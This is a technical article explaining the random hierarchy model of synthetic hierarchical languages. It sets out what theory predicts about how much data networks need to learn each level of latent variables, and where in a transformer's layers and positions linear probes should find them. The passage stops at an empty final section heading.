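# What the random hierarchy model predicts about latent variables inside language models

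## The random hierarchy model and the search for latent variables

The random hierarchy model (RHM) is a family of artificial languages that researchers use to study how neural networks learn structure from data. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which turns into a short group of hidden symbols. Each symbol in the group then turns into a group of its own, and after a fixed number of rounds the symbols become tokens, the units of text that a language model receives. The hidden symbols are the sentence's latent variables. They are roughly analogous to phrases and clauses in English, except that the experimenter knows exactly what they are.

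Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced the model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, which *Physical Review X* published the following year. They trained networks to predict the symbol at the top of the tree from the tokens at the bottom. Later papers trained language models on the same kind of data, in which a tree of hidden variables generates the text. This raises the question of whether theory predicts where in the trained model researchers will find each variable.

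It is hard even to ask whether a language model represents the hidden variables behind real text, because nobody has a list of them. A researcher who looks for one and fails cannot tell whether the network lacks it or whether the search had the wrong target. In artificial data, the hidden variables are known. Artificial data also have a decent record as a starting point for methods later used on large models. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the sparse autoencoder, a widely used tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features. It began as a hypothesis about how networks represent features, which researchers checked in a toy setting before they scaled the tool up to large models.

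### How the grammar works

An RHM has L + 1 levels, with tokens at level 0 and the root, the single starting symbol, at level L. (Some papers count from the root down.) Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. A rule replaces one symbol with an ordered group of s symbols from the level below, and every symbol above level 0 has m such rules. The researcher draws the rules at random once and keeps them for the whole experiment. To produce a sentence, a program picks a root symbol at random, applies one of its m rules, does the same to each resulting symbol, and stops after L rounds with s^L tokens. A symbol at level h therefore generates a stretch of s^h tokens, called its span.

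Of the v^s possible groups of children at each level, the grammar allows only vm, a fraction f = m/v^(s−1). *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) uses the term "synonyms" for the m groups that one parent can produce. Swapping one synonym for another leaves the sentence grammatical and everything above the swap unchanged.

Three simplifications set the RHM apart from grammars in general. First, the tree has the same shape for every sentence, so it is always clear which tokens belong together, and exact probabilities can be calculated. Second, the rules are unambiguous, meaning that no two symbols can produce the same group of children. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, explain that some such condition is necessary because, if random rules could overlap freely,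 the tokens would typically be almost independent of each other, and hardly any trace of the tree would remain for a learner to find. Third, the m rules of a symbol are equally likely. Natural language breaks all three conditions, which limits how far results on the RHM apply to it.

A grammar with v = 3, m = 2, s = 2 and L = 2 is small enough to write out in full.

| Level-2 symbol | Possible children | Level-1 symbol | Possible children |
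|---|---|---|---|
| A | ab or bc | a | 12 or 31 |
| B | ba or cc | b | 22 or 13 |
| C | ac or cb | c | 23 or 33 |

A's first rule gives ab. If a then becomes 31 and b becomes 22, the sentence is 3 1 2 2.

We can run the generation process backwards to recover the hidden symbols from the tokens. The tokens come in pairs. Only a can produce 31 and only b can produce 22, so the pairs came from a and b. Only A can produce ab, so the four tokens determine all three hidden symbols. Replacing 31 with its synonym 12 gives 1 2 2 2, which parses to the same a, b and A.

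Here f = 2/3, because six of the nine possible pairs are legal at each level; 11, 21 and 32 never occur as siblings. The number of different sentences is v times one factor of m for every hidden symbol in the tree, so 3 × 2³ = 24, out of 81 strings of four tokens. This number grows rapidly with depth. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) uses v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 5, which gives 32 tokens and 31 hidden symbols per sentence and about 3 × 10²⁹ possible sentences. The training set of 268 million covers almost none of them, so a model can't do well by memorising sentences. A program can still find the correct hidden symbols with little computation by parsing any sentence from the bottom up, as above.

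### From tokens to activations

A language model trains on next-token prediction. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows.

We can work out the ideal prediction for the small grammar by hand. After 3 1, the first level-1 symbol must be a. Only A and C have a rule that starts with a, so the second level-1 symbol is b or c with equal probability. The next token is therefore 2 with probability 1/2, and 1 or 3 with probability 1/4 each. The probabilities are exactly the same after 1 2, because 12 and 31 are synonyms. A predictor that has computed a no longer needs the pair it came from. The same holds in any RHM because, as Cagnetta and Acevedo note, the parent captures the whole effect of its children on later tokens. Latent variables are therefore useful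 for prediction, even though the training objective scores only the prediction.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. For a model with two layers, *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) writes the final vector as the sum of five terms: the initial embedding and two outputs from each layer.

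The result is a grid with one vector for each layer and token position. Cagnetta and Acevedo's transformer has five layers above the embeddings, and each vector contains 768 numbers. Its input is a start marker followed by the first 31 tokens of a sentence. Locating a latent variable means naming cells of this grid.

Models that write from left to right also have a causal mask, which prevents attention to later tokens. At every layer, the vector at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t, which limits what each column of the grid can contain, however good the network is. In 3 1 2 2, the vector at position 1 depends only on the 3, and a sentence that opens with 3 is equally likely to have a or c as its first hidden symbol (33 comes from c). The token at position 2 shows that the symbol is a. By then B has been ruled out as the root, but A and C remain equally likely through position 3. Only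 the last token shows that the second hidden symbol is b and the root is A.

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a vector encodes. The probe is a classifier or regression that uses weighted sums of the vector's numbers to predict a chosen variable, such as the parent of the last two tokens. Researchers fit the weights on sentences for which the variable is known, then test the probe on new sentences.

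The practice relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent every feature they use this way, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models appear to arrange in a circle. Many cases support the weak version, but it is very hard to refute, and success with one feature in one model doesn't guarantee success with another.

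For the RHM the hypothesis takes a concrete form. Cagnetta and Acevedo write the activation at a given layer and position as

φ = Σ_Z A_Z e_Z + ε

where the sum runs over every symbol Z in the tree, tokens included. The term e_Z is a list of v entries with a single 1 that marks which value Z has, and A_Z holds one vector for each of those values. The remainder ε collects whatever no such sum can express. If the network stores its latent variables linearly, the sum should account for most of the activation.

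### Presence and readability

In the RHM, every latent variable is a function of the tokens, so any layer that preserves the tokens also preserves the information about the whole tree of latent variables, even in an untrained network.

Layers do preserve the tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard left-to-right transformer, two different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last token, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. The full set of vectors at any one layer therefore also identifies the prompt. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, and one can build exceptions by hand, such as by giving two tokens the same embedding. Such exceptions do not seem to occur in practice, since billions of comparisons across six language models found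 no two prompts with the same vector.

The embedding layer, the last layer, and a network with random weights all contain the tree, so testing whether the tree is present cannot locate it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion for real languages in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They showed that the vectors of BERT, an early transformer, cannot hold more information about a sentence's syntax than the sentence itself, and that they hold exactly as much if no two sentences share the same vectors. They suggested that a network might change the "ease of extraction", and urged the field to define that properly.

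*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers such a definition. Ordinary information theory puts no limit on how much an observer can compute, so an encrypted message counts as fully informative about the plans it describes. Xu and colleagues instead fix a set of predictors and count only the information that those predictors can use. Decrypting the message therefore creates a great deal of usable information, even though it adds no information in the ordinary sense. If the predictors are linear regressions, the measure reduces (up to a scale factor) to R², the share of a variable's variance that the regression explains. A layer can make a latent variable appear in this sense by putting information that was already in the tokens into a form that a linear function can use.

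In the small grammar, the two tokens of a pair determine whether their parent is b, but a linear readout cannot identify b before the first layer, where the vector simply lists the two tokens. Such a readout adds a score for the first token to a score for the second and compares the total with a cut-off. The children of b are 22 and 13, while 12 comes from a and 23 comes from c. Together, 22 and 13 have the same tokens in the same places as 12 and 23: a 1 and a 2 in first place, and a 2 and a 3 in second. The scores of 22 and 13 therefore have the same sum as the scores of 12 and 23, so no cut-off can have both 22 and 13 above it and both 12 and 23 below it. The network has to combine the two tokens nonlinearly before a linear readout can identify b.

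This grammar is small enough that a linear readout can at least put the parents in order. If first tokens 1, 2 and 3 score 1, 0 and 0 respectively, and second tokens 1, 2 and 3 score 2, 1 and 0, then both versions of a total 2, both versions of b total 1 and both versions of c total 0. Larger grammars generally don't allow this. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate in the 2023 paper that giving equal scores to all synonyms imposes v(m − 1) conditions on only vs weights. Once m exceeds s + 1, the only way to meet these conditions, in general, is to score everything alike. For example, with v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, there are 224 conditions and 64 weights.

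*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives one reason to make linear the standard for "easily readable": neural networks are full of linear maps, so later layers can handle a feature that lies along a direction with little distortion. Pimentel and colleagues argue against restricting probes at all, because the best predictor gives the best estimate of the information. That is right if the aim is to measure whether the information is present, but the answer to that question is the same everywhere. The linear standard is still a choice, since a network could make good use of a variable stored in a curved arrangement. Probes also have pitfalls, including some success on layers with random weights.

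How the researcher defines the variable also matters. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes that classified them as "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth layer. Since the players generally alternate, the two descriptions carry nearly the same information once one knows whose turn it is, but the network represented only one of them linearly. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only relative to a particular model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. An RHM specifies the feature and the dataset exactly, leaving the location to be predicted by theory.

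## Which latent variables can be learned, and from how much data

Anyone who has the rules of an RHM can parse its sentences from the bottom up, but a language model in training has only the sentences and must work out from them which groups of tokens share a parent. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) proposed in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* that networks do this by detecting correlations between tokens, and calculated how much data it takes to detect each correlation. This leads to the order prediction, which is that a network learns low-level latent variables first and needs many times more data for each further level.

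Unless noted otherwise, the calculations below use a simplified task in which the model reads every token of a sentence except the last and predicts the last token. P is the number of training sentences.

### Grouping synonyms

Synonyms have the same statistical relationship with every token outside the group, because children affect the rest of the sentence only through their parent. In the small grammar above, a sentence that starts with 12 or its synonym 31 ends in 3 with probability 3/4 and in 2 with probability 1/4. A sentence that starts with 22 or 13, which both come from b, ends in 3 with probability 1/2, and in 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each.

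A learner can use this without knowing any rules. It makes a table with one row for each opening pair, counts how often each last token occurs with that pair, and groups pairs with matching rows into clusters. The cluster containing 12 and 31 represents the hidden symbol a. Replacing every pair with its cluster's label gives a sequence of level-1 symbols half as long as the original, and the learner can then repeat the procedure one level up.

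The method can wrongly merge symbols in a grammar this small. The rows for 23 and 33, which come from c, happen to match the rows for 12 and 31, so the learner would put a and c in the same cluster. This doesn't hurt its predictions, because the rest of the sentence has exactly the same possibilities after an opening a as after an opening c. Two symbols rarely match so closely when the rules are random and the vocabulary is large.

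A network trained on sentences alone can learn levels 1 to L − 1 at most. It cannot learn the root, because the root's span covers the whole sentence, leaving no token outside it to compare with. Korchinski and colleagues point out that a learner without labels can find out which groups of level-(L−1) symbols are legal, but not which of those groups share a root symbol.

Recovering the hidden symbols makes the prediction task much smaller. With s = 2 and L = 4, the last token follows 15 others, but a learner with the right hidden symbols needs only four variables to predict it. These are its sibling token and the siblings of its ancestors, one latent variable at each of levels 1, 2 and 3. A learner that ignored the hidden symbols and counted complete contexts would need about as many sentences as the grammar can produce, which is 11 trillion for v = 24 and m = 6.

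### Signal and noise

With a finite training set, the rows of the table are noisy. Two synonyms will have slightly different counts by chance, and the learner can recognise them as synonyms only if the real differences between non-synonyms are larger than these chance differences.

The correlation between a group μ and a last token ν is

C(μ, ν) = P(μ, ν) − P(μ) P(ν)

which is the probability of seeing them together minus the probability if they were independent. Over random grammars C averages to zero, so its typical size comes from the average of C². In the 2025 paper, Cagnetta and colleagues give a simple rule for this average: it shrinks by a factor of m for every production rule on the path through the tree from the group to the token. Each rule is a choice among m equally likely options, and each choice weakens the link between the two ends of the path.

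Take the pair just before the last token's own pair. If the two pairs share a grandparent, the path contains three rules: one that produced the first pair, one that produced the last token, and one that produced their parents. If the lowest common ancestor sits at level h + 1 instead, the path contains 2h + 1 rules. For large v and m, the signal is

average C² ≈ 1/(v²m) × (1 − f)/(v m^(2h+1))

and the variance that comes from estimating C on P sentences is

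noise ≈ 1/(v²m) × 1/P

The factor 1/(v²m) is the probability of any one combination, since there are vm legal groups and v possible last tokens. It appears in both expressions and cancels. The signal equals the noise when

P = v m^(2h+1)/(1 − f)

Cagnetta and Wyart interpret this formula, without the factor 1 − f, as the number of ways to generate the two ends of the path. There are v choices for the common ancestor, m choices for its rule, and m² choices for each generation below it (m on each branch). The learner needs roughly one sentence for each way of generating the two ends.

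For example, with v = 24, m = 6 and s = 2, there are 144 legal pairs and 24 last tokens, which make 3,456 combinations. For the nearest pair, the formula gives P = 6,912, so each combination appears twice on average. A count of 2 fluctuates by about √2, or 71% of its value. The true departures from independence at that distance are also about 71%, so they start to be distinguishable from sampling noise at this P.

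### The cost of each level

The formula gives the point at which a correlation becomes detectable, but applying it to networks requires an assumption. The general version, from Korchinski and colleagues, is that gradient descent extracts a feature of the input whenever the feature's correlation with the prediction target rises above the sampling noise. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that they have not proved this assumption. A network could in principle miss a detectable correlation, or find one using cleverer statistics than the calculation allows for.

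Under this assumption, a transformer that predicts the last token learns level-h latent variables from about

P_h = v m^(2h+1)/(1 − f)

sentences. The exponent rises by two per level because the bottleneck is always at the bottom of the tree. To identify a level-2 symbol, the learner first needs the symbol's level-1 children, and it has to find those from pairs of tokens that are now five rules away from the last token. Once it has them, the level-2 symbol comes at no further cost, because a pair of level-1 symbols is only four rules away and so has a stronger correlation with the target.

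A convolutional network can take a shortcut. Such a network applies the same weights to every group in a layer, so what it learns from the nearest pair it can use on all the others. It gets level-1 symbols across the whole sentence for the price of the nearest one. To learn level 2, it then needs only the four-rule correlation, and in general

P_h = v m^(h+2)/(1 − f)

For the example grammar, f = 0.25 and the two formulas give the following.

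| Level h | Typical departure from independence between a token pair and the last token | Sentences needed, transformer | Sentences needed, with weight sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 6,900 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 12% | 249,000 | 41,500 |
| 3 | 2% | 9.0 million | 249,000 |

The transformer needs m² = 36 times as much data for each level as for the one below, compared with m = 6 times with weight sharing. A level-h span has s^h tokens, so the amount of data needed grows as a power of the span's length, while the number of possible sentences grows exponentially. The 9.0 million sentences needed for level 3 are less than a millionth of what the grammar can produce. The ratios between levels are more reliable than the absolute numbers because the calculation sets signal equal to noise, which leaves out constant factors.

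### When every group is legal

Both formulas contain the factor 1/(1 − f), which grows without bound as f approaches 1. The smallest grammar with f = 1 is the parity grammar, which has v = m = s = 2 and the rules 0 → 00 or 11 and 1 → 01 or 10. Each hidden symbol is 0 if its children contain an even number of 1s and 1 otherwise, so the root is the parity of the whole sentence.

All four pairs are legal, so f = 1, and the grammar produces every string of 0s and 1s equally often. The next token is therefore 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever came before. Anyone with the rules can still compute the tree from the tokens, but the tree doesn't help predict the next token, so no amount of text would lead a language model to learn it. The same is true of every RHM with f = 1, regardless of vocabulary size. A latent variable can help a model predict tokens only if it is statistically related to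 tokens outside its own span.

### Learning curves

If the theory is right, the loss should fall in steps, with a drop each time the model gains access to another latent variable. Cagnetta and Wyart also derived the approximate height of the steps. For v = 24 and m = 6, their recursion implies that the average number of last tokens compatible with the context falls from 24 to 6.7 when the model uses the sibling token, and then to 2.6, 1.6 and 1.3 as it adds latent variables at levels 1, 2 and 3. The first drop needs no latent variables and should come after only about 200 sentences.

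When three-layer transformers were trained on grammars with L = 3, v = 32 and m = 8 or 11, the loss fell in steps near the predicted training set sizes, which the paper describes as "good qualitative agreement". A model trained with only the last three tokens before the target as context followed the first two steps and then levelled off, which confirms that the later steps come from more distant parts of the sentence. Convolutional networks had similar curves, but the theory doesn't capture the quantitative differences between architectures.

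In the 2025 paper, Cagnetta and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on the grammar in the table, with L = 4. They drew fresh sentences at every training step, so the amount of data grew in proportion to training time. They also calculated the loss of ideal predictors that use only the last 1, 3, 7 or 15 tokens of context. During training, the transformer's loss fell from each of these values to the next, in order of increasing context length.

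The steps add up to a scaling law. Each further level multiplies the remaining excess loss by about f and the data requirement by m², so the excess loss falls as

P^(log f / (2 log m)) for transformers, and P^(log f / log m) for convolutional networks.

In the example grammar, the exponents are −0.39 for the transformer and −0.77 for the convolutional network, so ten times more data reduces their excess losses by factors of 2.4 and 5.9 respectively. The measured curves followed the predicted slopes for several values of v and m. Replacing Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, with plain gradient descent delayed the transformer by a constant factor but didn't change its slope.

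Convolutional networks differ from transformers both in sharing weights and in processing only neighbouring groups. To separate the two effects, Cagnetta and colleagues trained locally connected networks, which process the same neighbouring groups but have separate weights for each position. These performed as well as the convolutional networks through the first two drops in loss, up to and including the level-1 variables. After that they did worse, and their loss curve had the same shape as the transformers'. This matches the table, where weight sharing makes no difference at level 1 and a growing difference above it. I think this is the best evidence for the mechanism behind the formulas, because a general advantage of convolutional networks would have appeared from the start.

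The transformer formula may overestimate the data needed for other training tasks. Korchinski and colleagues trained a transformer to fill in masked tokens anywhere in the sentence, on grammars with v = 16, s = 2, L = 4 and m from 3 to 7. The data needed to learn the tree up to level 3 grew as m⁵, as the formula with weight sharing predicts, rather than as m⁷, as the last-token formula predicts. This is likely because when any token can be the target, every pair in the sentence has a target close by, so the model never has to learn low-level symbols from distant targets. Ordinary next-token training also has targets throughout the sentence, but a group can help predict only the tokens after it, so it is less clear which exponent applies. Both formulas predict that the levels are learned in the same order.

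The order of learning depends on the grammar using many rules. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained transformers on four-token sentences from grammars in which any symbol can produce any pair, with random and unequal probabilities. When many pairs had appreciable probability, the transformer learned to use the sibling token after a number of steps proportional to the vocabulary size V, and the other two tokens only after a number proportional to V³. At V = 48, the plateau in between lasted about three orders of magnitude of training time. When nearly all of each symbol's probability was on a few pairs, the loss fell in a single drop, after a number of steps proportional to √V.

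The RHM formulas are consistent with this, since they separate consecutive levels by a factor of m² or m, which shrinks as m does. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derive the V and √V results from a simple linear model but leave open whether correlations like those described above explain the V³ result.

### Learning from labels

In classification, the original task for the RHM, the network sees the whole sentence and predicts the root. Cagnetta and colleagues (2023) found that deep networks need about n_c m^L labelled examples, where n_c is the number of classes. With 24 classes, m = 6 and L = 4, that is about 31,000. A group of tokens is L rules away from the root, so its correlation with the label stands out from sampling noise only at about n_c m^L examples.

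A network trained to predict the label learns all the levels together. The groups of tokens at the bottom are furthest from the label and have the weakest correlation with it, so learning them, which is the first step, takes the most data. A training set large enough for that step is more than large enough for the rest. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by swapping synonyms at different levels and measuring how much the network's activations changed. The activations stopped responding to swaps at every level at about the same training set size. The bottom-up order in time therefore comes from predicting tokens, and a hierarchy in the data does not guarantee it.

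Many of the 2023 experiments used m = v and s = 2, so f = 1 and the sentences alone contained no correlations. The labels supplied the signal instead. Parity remains hard even with labels, because the root is independent of any incomplete part of the sentence. Cagnetta and colleagues built larger grammars with the same property, in which every group occurs equally often in every class. Deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing on these grammars, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible sentences.

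The link between correlations and gradient descent also has the most theoretical support in classification. The 2023 paper analyses a two-layer network that sees one group of tokens and takes a single step of gradient descent. The change in the weights for a group depends only on how often that group occurs with each class. Synonyms occur equally often with any given class, so given enough data they receive the same update, and the network starts to treat them alike. This takes about n_c m^L examples, both in the calculation and in experiments. A clustering algorithm that compares whole rows of the table could find the synonyms with fewer, about √n_c m^L.

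Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the whole task with gradient descent from roughly m^L examples. Each layer learns to map a group of tokens or symbols to the label probabilities given that group. Because these probabilities are the same for synonyms, they can represent the hidden symbol. The proof simplifies learning by matching the architecture to the tree and training the layers one at a time, with each layer predicting the label directly from the first group at its level. The grammar must also give non-synonyms sufficiently different label probabilities, which the paper verifies for a certain family of random grammars. The theorem does not cover the usual practice of training all layers at once, nor does it cover transformers or next-token prediction.

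### Predicting latent variables instead of tokens

When a network predicts tokens, higher levels cost more because the target stays at the bottom of the tree while the groups that the learner needs to cluster move up and away from it. Korchinski and colleagues asked what happens if the target moves up as well. Once the learner has found the level-1 symbols, it predicts level-1 symbols in place of tokens, then level-2 symbols, and so on. The path between a group and its target then contains three rules at every level, and the data requirement stays at about

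v m³/(1 − f)

for the whole tree below the root, apart from logarithmic factors. In the example grammar this is 6,900 sentences for each level, including level 3, for which a transformer predicting last tokens would need 9.0 million. The learner can reuse the same sentences for every level.

The proof covers an algorithm that works level by level, clustering groups by the symbols that occur near them. It assumes that all legal groups are about equally common, that different parents have sufficiently different neighbours, and that the clustering step tolerates small errors. In simulations, the amount of data required grew as m to the power 3.1 ± 0.3. For a neural network made of stacked prediction and clustering modules, the exponent was 2.9, and the amount of data required did not change noticeably as L went from 3 to 7.

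An existing method, data2vec, seems to do the same thing without explicit clustering. A student network receives a sentence with some tokens masked and learns to predict the internal activations of a teacher network that receives the full sentence. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. Korchinski and colleagues argue that whenever the student learns a new level of latent variables, that level soon appears in the teacher's activations and becomes part of the student's next target. Their explanation makes the same assumption about gradient descent as the theory of token prediction. It also assumes that the latent variables learned so far appear linearly in the teacher's activations, which they checked numerically. On grammars with L = 4, the measured exponent for data2vec was 2.8, with an uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4. The m⁵ result for masked tokens came from the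 same transformer on the same data, so the difference is due to the training target.

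## What the theory predicts about layers, positions and linear readout

The theory of data requirements predicts which groups of tokens a network can learn to treat alike, and how many sentences that takes. It does not imply that abstract latent variables become linearly readable at particular layers, because its predictions would be the same wherever the network stored those variables and in whatever format. The predictions about layers, positions and persistence therefore need separate arguments. Parts of these arguments follow exactly from the grammar, while the rest depends on assumptions about how trained networks organise their computation.

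### The layer prediction

The layer prediction is that a level-h latent variable first becomes linearly readable at about layer h. It rests on the fact that a parent is generally not a linear function of its children. The symbol b in the small grammar was one example. Cagnetta and Acevedo give the general version for the RHM, in which the pair of children determines the parent, but the parent can't be written as a function of one child plus a function of the other. If a layer contains only linear codes for the children, a linear readout of it can't fully recover the parent. The network has to combine the children nonlinearly, and then do the same with the resulting parents to reach the next level.

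If each level takes one nonlinear step, a level-h variable appears at layer h or later. This is a strict minimum only for a network that builds each level from linear codes of the level below. A wide enough network could in principle skip levels by memorising which variable produces each complete string of tokens. A feed-forward network can memorise any table if it has one hidden unit per entry, so the size of the table gives a rough idea of the width needed. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, there are 256 legal strings for a level-1 span, 16,384 for a level-2 span and 67 million for a level-3 span. A network that goes level by level needs only 256 entries for each level. The feed-forward networks in Cagnetta and Acevedo's transformer have 3,072 hidden units, which at one unit per entry is enough for the 256 pairs but not for the 16,384 four-token strings. This makes one level per layer plausible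 but doesn't prove it, because fewer units might be enough to memorise the same table.

When symbols have fewer rules, the table of strings is smaller, so skipping a level should be easier. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta have preliminary evidence of this from their two-level grammars. When nearly all of each symbol's probability was on a few pairs, a transformer with one attention layer seemed to be enough to reach the lowest possible loss. In a grammar that spread the probability over more pairs, the transformer needed a second attention layer.

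The argument also allows a variable to appear later than layer h. Cagnetta and Acevedo used a five-layer transformer for a five-level grammar, which left little room for delay, and they explicitly assume that each layer resolves one level. A network with more layers than the grammar has levels could spread the same computation over more layers.

The ideal algorithm for next-token prediction doesn't use one layer per level either. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of artificial languages that share the upper rules of an RHM but have different lower rules. They built a theoretical network from belief propagation, an exact method for computing probabilities on a tree by passing messages between neighbouring symbols. Each message is a list of v numbers giving the current belief about one hidden symbol, and each layer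 computes the next message in the sequence.

For L = 4, layers 1 to 3 of this network move up the tree, computing beliefs about the current token's ancestors at levels 1, 2 and 3. Layers 4 to 6 move back down through the next token's ancestors at levels 3, 2 and 1, and layer 7 gives the probabilities for the next token. In general this takes 2L − 1 layers. A level-1 variable may therefore appear at layer 1, as an ancestor of the current token, or at layer 6, as an ancestor of the next one. Zhou and colleagues found a shortcut with L + 1 steps, which replaces the downward half with a single final step.

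Trained transformers matched either the full schedule or the shortcut, depending on the amount of training data and how often the training sentences mixed the two languages. The test was indirect, as it compared how similar the activations for a sentence and its translation were at each layer. Both schedules have the same upward half, so both agree with the layer prediction for variables whose spans are complete. However, adding layers beyond the required seven stretched the similarity profile across the deeper network, so the h in "layer h" is meaningful only when the network has about as many layers as the algorithm has steps. If the training set is too small for the network to learn the upper levels, some layers are idle, and Doshi and colleagues had to assume a location for them and chose the middle.

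The layer prediction is a heuristic because it assumes that layer numbers match level numbers. A nonlinear step is strictly necessary, though, and any network that builds the tree from the bottom up computes lower levels before higher ones.

### The position prediction

The causal mask hides later tokens from a left-to-right model, so several values of a span's latent variable usually remain possible until the span's last token arrives. With v = 32 and m = 8, for example, a given token can start about eight legal pairs, which come from about seven different parents. Earlier parts of the sentence may make some of these parents more likely, but no readout, linear or nonlinear, can identify the parent with certainty while more than one remains possible. This half of the position prediction follows from the causal mask and the grammar, so it holds whatever the model's weights are.

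This prediction applies only to full readability. A good predictor also estimates the latent variables of unfinished spans, so a probe should partly succeed before a span ends. In a grammar with few rules, the first token of a pair may occur under only one parent, which makes the parent certain one token early.

The other half of the prediction is that the network will make the variable readable once the span is complete. The reason to expect this is that the parent of a completed span summarises everything in the span that later tokens depend on. If p₁ is the parent of the first two tokens, then

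P(x₃, x₄, … | x₁, x₂) = P(x₃, x₄, … | p₁)

This equation is exact because the first pair affects the rest of the sentence only through p₁. Computing p₁ reduces 256 possible pairs to 32 symbols. It also lets the network pool what it learns from sentences that begin with any of the eight synonyms, so Cagnetta and Acevedo describe this encoding as favourable for both representation and sample efficiency. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares the clustering of synonyms to the renormalisation group, a method in physics that repeatedly replaces small-scale variables with a coarser summary. In both cases, the summary preserves the information the details carry about their surroundings.

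The equation shows that p₁ is enough for prediction, but not that a transformer must compute it. A recurrent network has to compress the past because it carries a single vector from one token to the next. A transformer can attend to x₁ and x₂ from any later position, and could recompute their joint effect each time. We therefore expect it to store p₁ at position 2 only because that would avoid repeating the computation.

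Economy also gives no reason to encode a variable that doesn't help prediction. Examples include the root and every latent variable in the parity grammar, and the distinction between a and c at the start of a sentence in the small grammar. Failing to find any of these with a probe doesn't count against the theory.

The position prediction doesn't apply to five of the 31 hidden symbols, because their spans are never complete in the input. Cagnetta and Acevedo's transformer never receives the 32nd token of a sentence as input, and one hidden symbol at each of levels 1 to 5 has a span that ends with that token.

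### The persistence prediction and the ideal pattern

Applying the same summary repeatedly gives the persistence prediction. Take the first eight tokens of a longer sentence with s = 2. Call the parents of the four pairs p₁ to p₄, the two level-2 variables above them q₁ and q₂, and the level-3 variable above those r. After seven tokens, q₁ summarises the first four, p₃ summarises the next two, and x₇ has no completed parent yet, so

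P(x₈, x₉, … | x₁, …, x₇) = P(x₈, x₉, … | q₁, p₃, x₇)

With m = 8, there are 8³ ways to expand q₁ into four tokens and eight ways to expand p₃ into two. Each combination of q₁, p₃ and x₇ therefore corresponds to 4,096 openings, all with the same continuations.

The eighth token completes three spans. It reveals p₄, then p₃ and p₄ together give q₂, and q₁ and q₂ together give r. From then on, r alone summarises all eight tokens. So q₁ is useful in its own right at positions 4 to 7, and afterwards matters only through r. In general, if a level-h variable is the kth of its parent's s children, it is useful in its own right for (s − k)s^h positions, starting with the last token of its span. For s = 2, that is 2^h positions for a left child and none for a right child, because a right child's span ends at the same token as its parent's.

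Cagnetta and Acevedo turn this into an ideal pattern by assuming that each layer resolves one more level. For the eight tokens it looks like this:

| Position | Embeddings | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| 2 | x₂ | p₁ | p₁ | p₁ |
| 3 | x₃ | x₃ | x₃, p₁ | x₃, p₁ |
| 4 | x₄ | p₂ | q₁ | q₁ |
| 5 | x₅ | x₅ | x₅ | x₅, q₁ |
| 6 | x₆ | p₃ | p₃ | p₃, q₁ |
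| 7 | x₇ | x₇ | x₇, p₃ | x₇, p₃, q₁ |
| 8 | x₈ | p₄ | q₂ | r |

Layer 1 replaces the second token of each pair with the pair's parent. p₁ influences tokens 3 and 4 through q₁, which is a level-2 relationship, so position 3 gets p₁ only at layer 2. Similarly, q₁ appears at position 4 after layer 2 but doesn't spread to positions 5 to 7 until layer 3. The right-hand children p₂ and p₄ are present only in the output of layer 1, because their parents replace them at layer 2.

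The last column matches the binary expansion of each position number. Position 7 has one variable for the first four tokens, one for the next two and one for the last, because 7 = 4 + 2 + 1. Position 8 needs only one because 8 is itself a power of two.

The grammar determines exactly which variables are useful at each position, but not whether a network stores them in that form. The best prediction at position 5 depends on q₁, so information about q₁ has to reach that position before the output. It could arrive in another form, such as a belief about q₂ or x₆. The downward half of Doshi and colleagues' network produces beliefs of this kind.

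It is also uncertain whether a code disappears once it is no longer useful. The theory derives when a variable starts and stops being useful, but not when its code appears or disappears. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so to clear p₂ from position 4, layer 2 would have to write something that cancels it. Doshi and colleagues' network instead accumulates messages on the way up, so its vector for position 4 after layer 2 contains both p₂ and q₁. They point out that leftover messages do no harm as long as they don't interfere with later computation. In their model, a message that is no longer needed on the way down can fade gradually over the remaining layers. The model matched trained transformers significantly better when the message lost half its strength at each layer.

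### Where a linear format could come from

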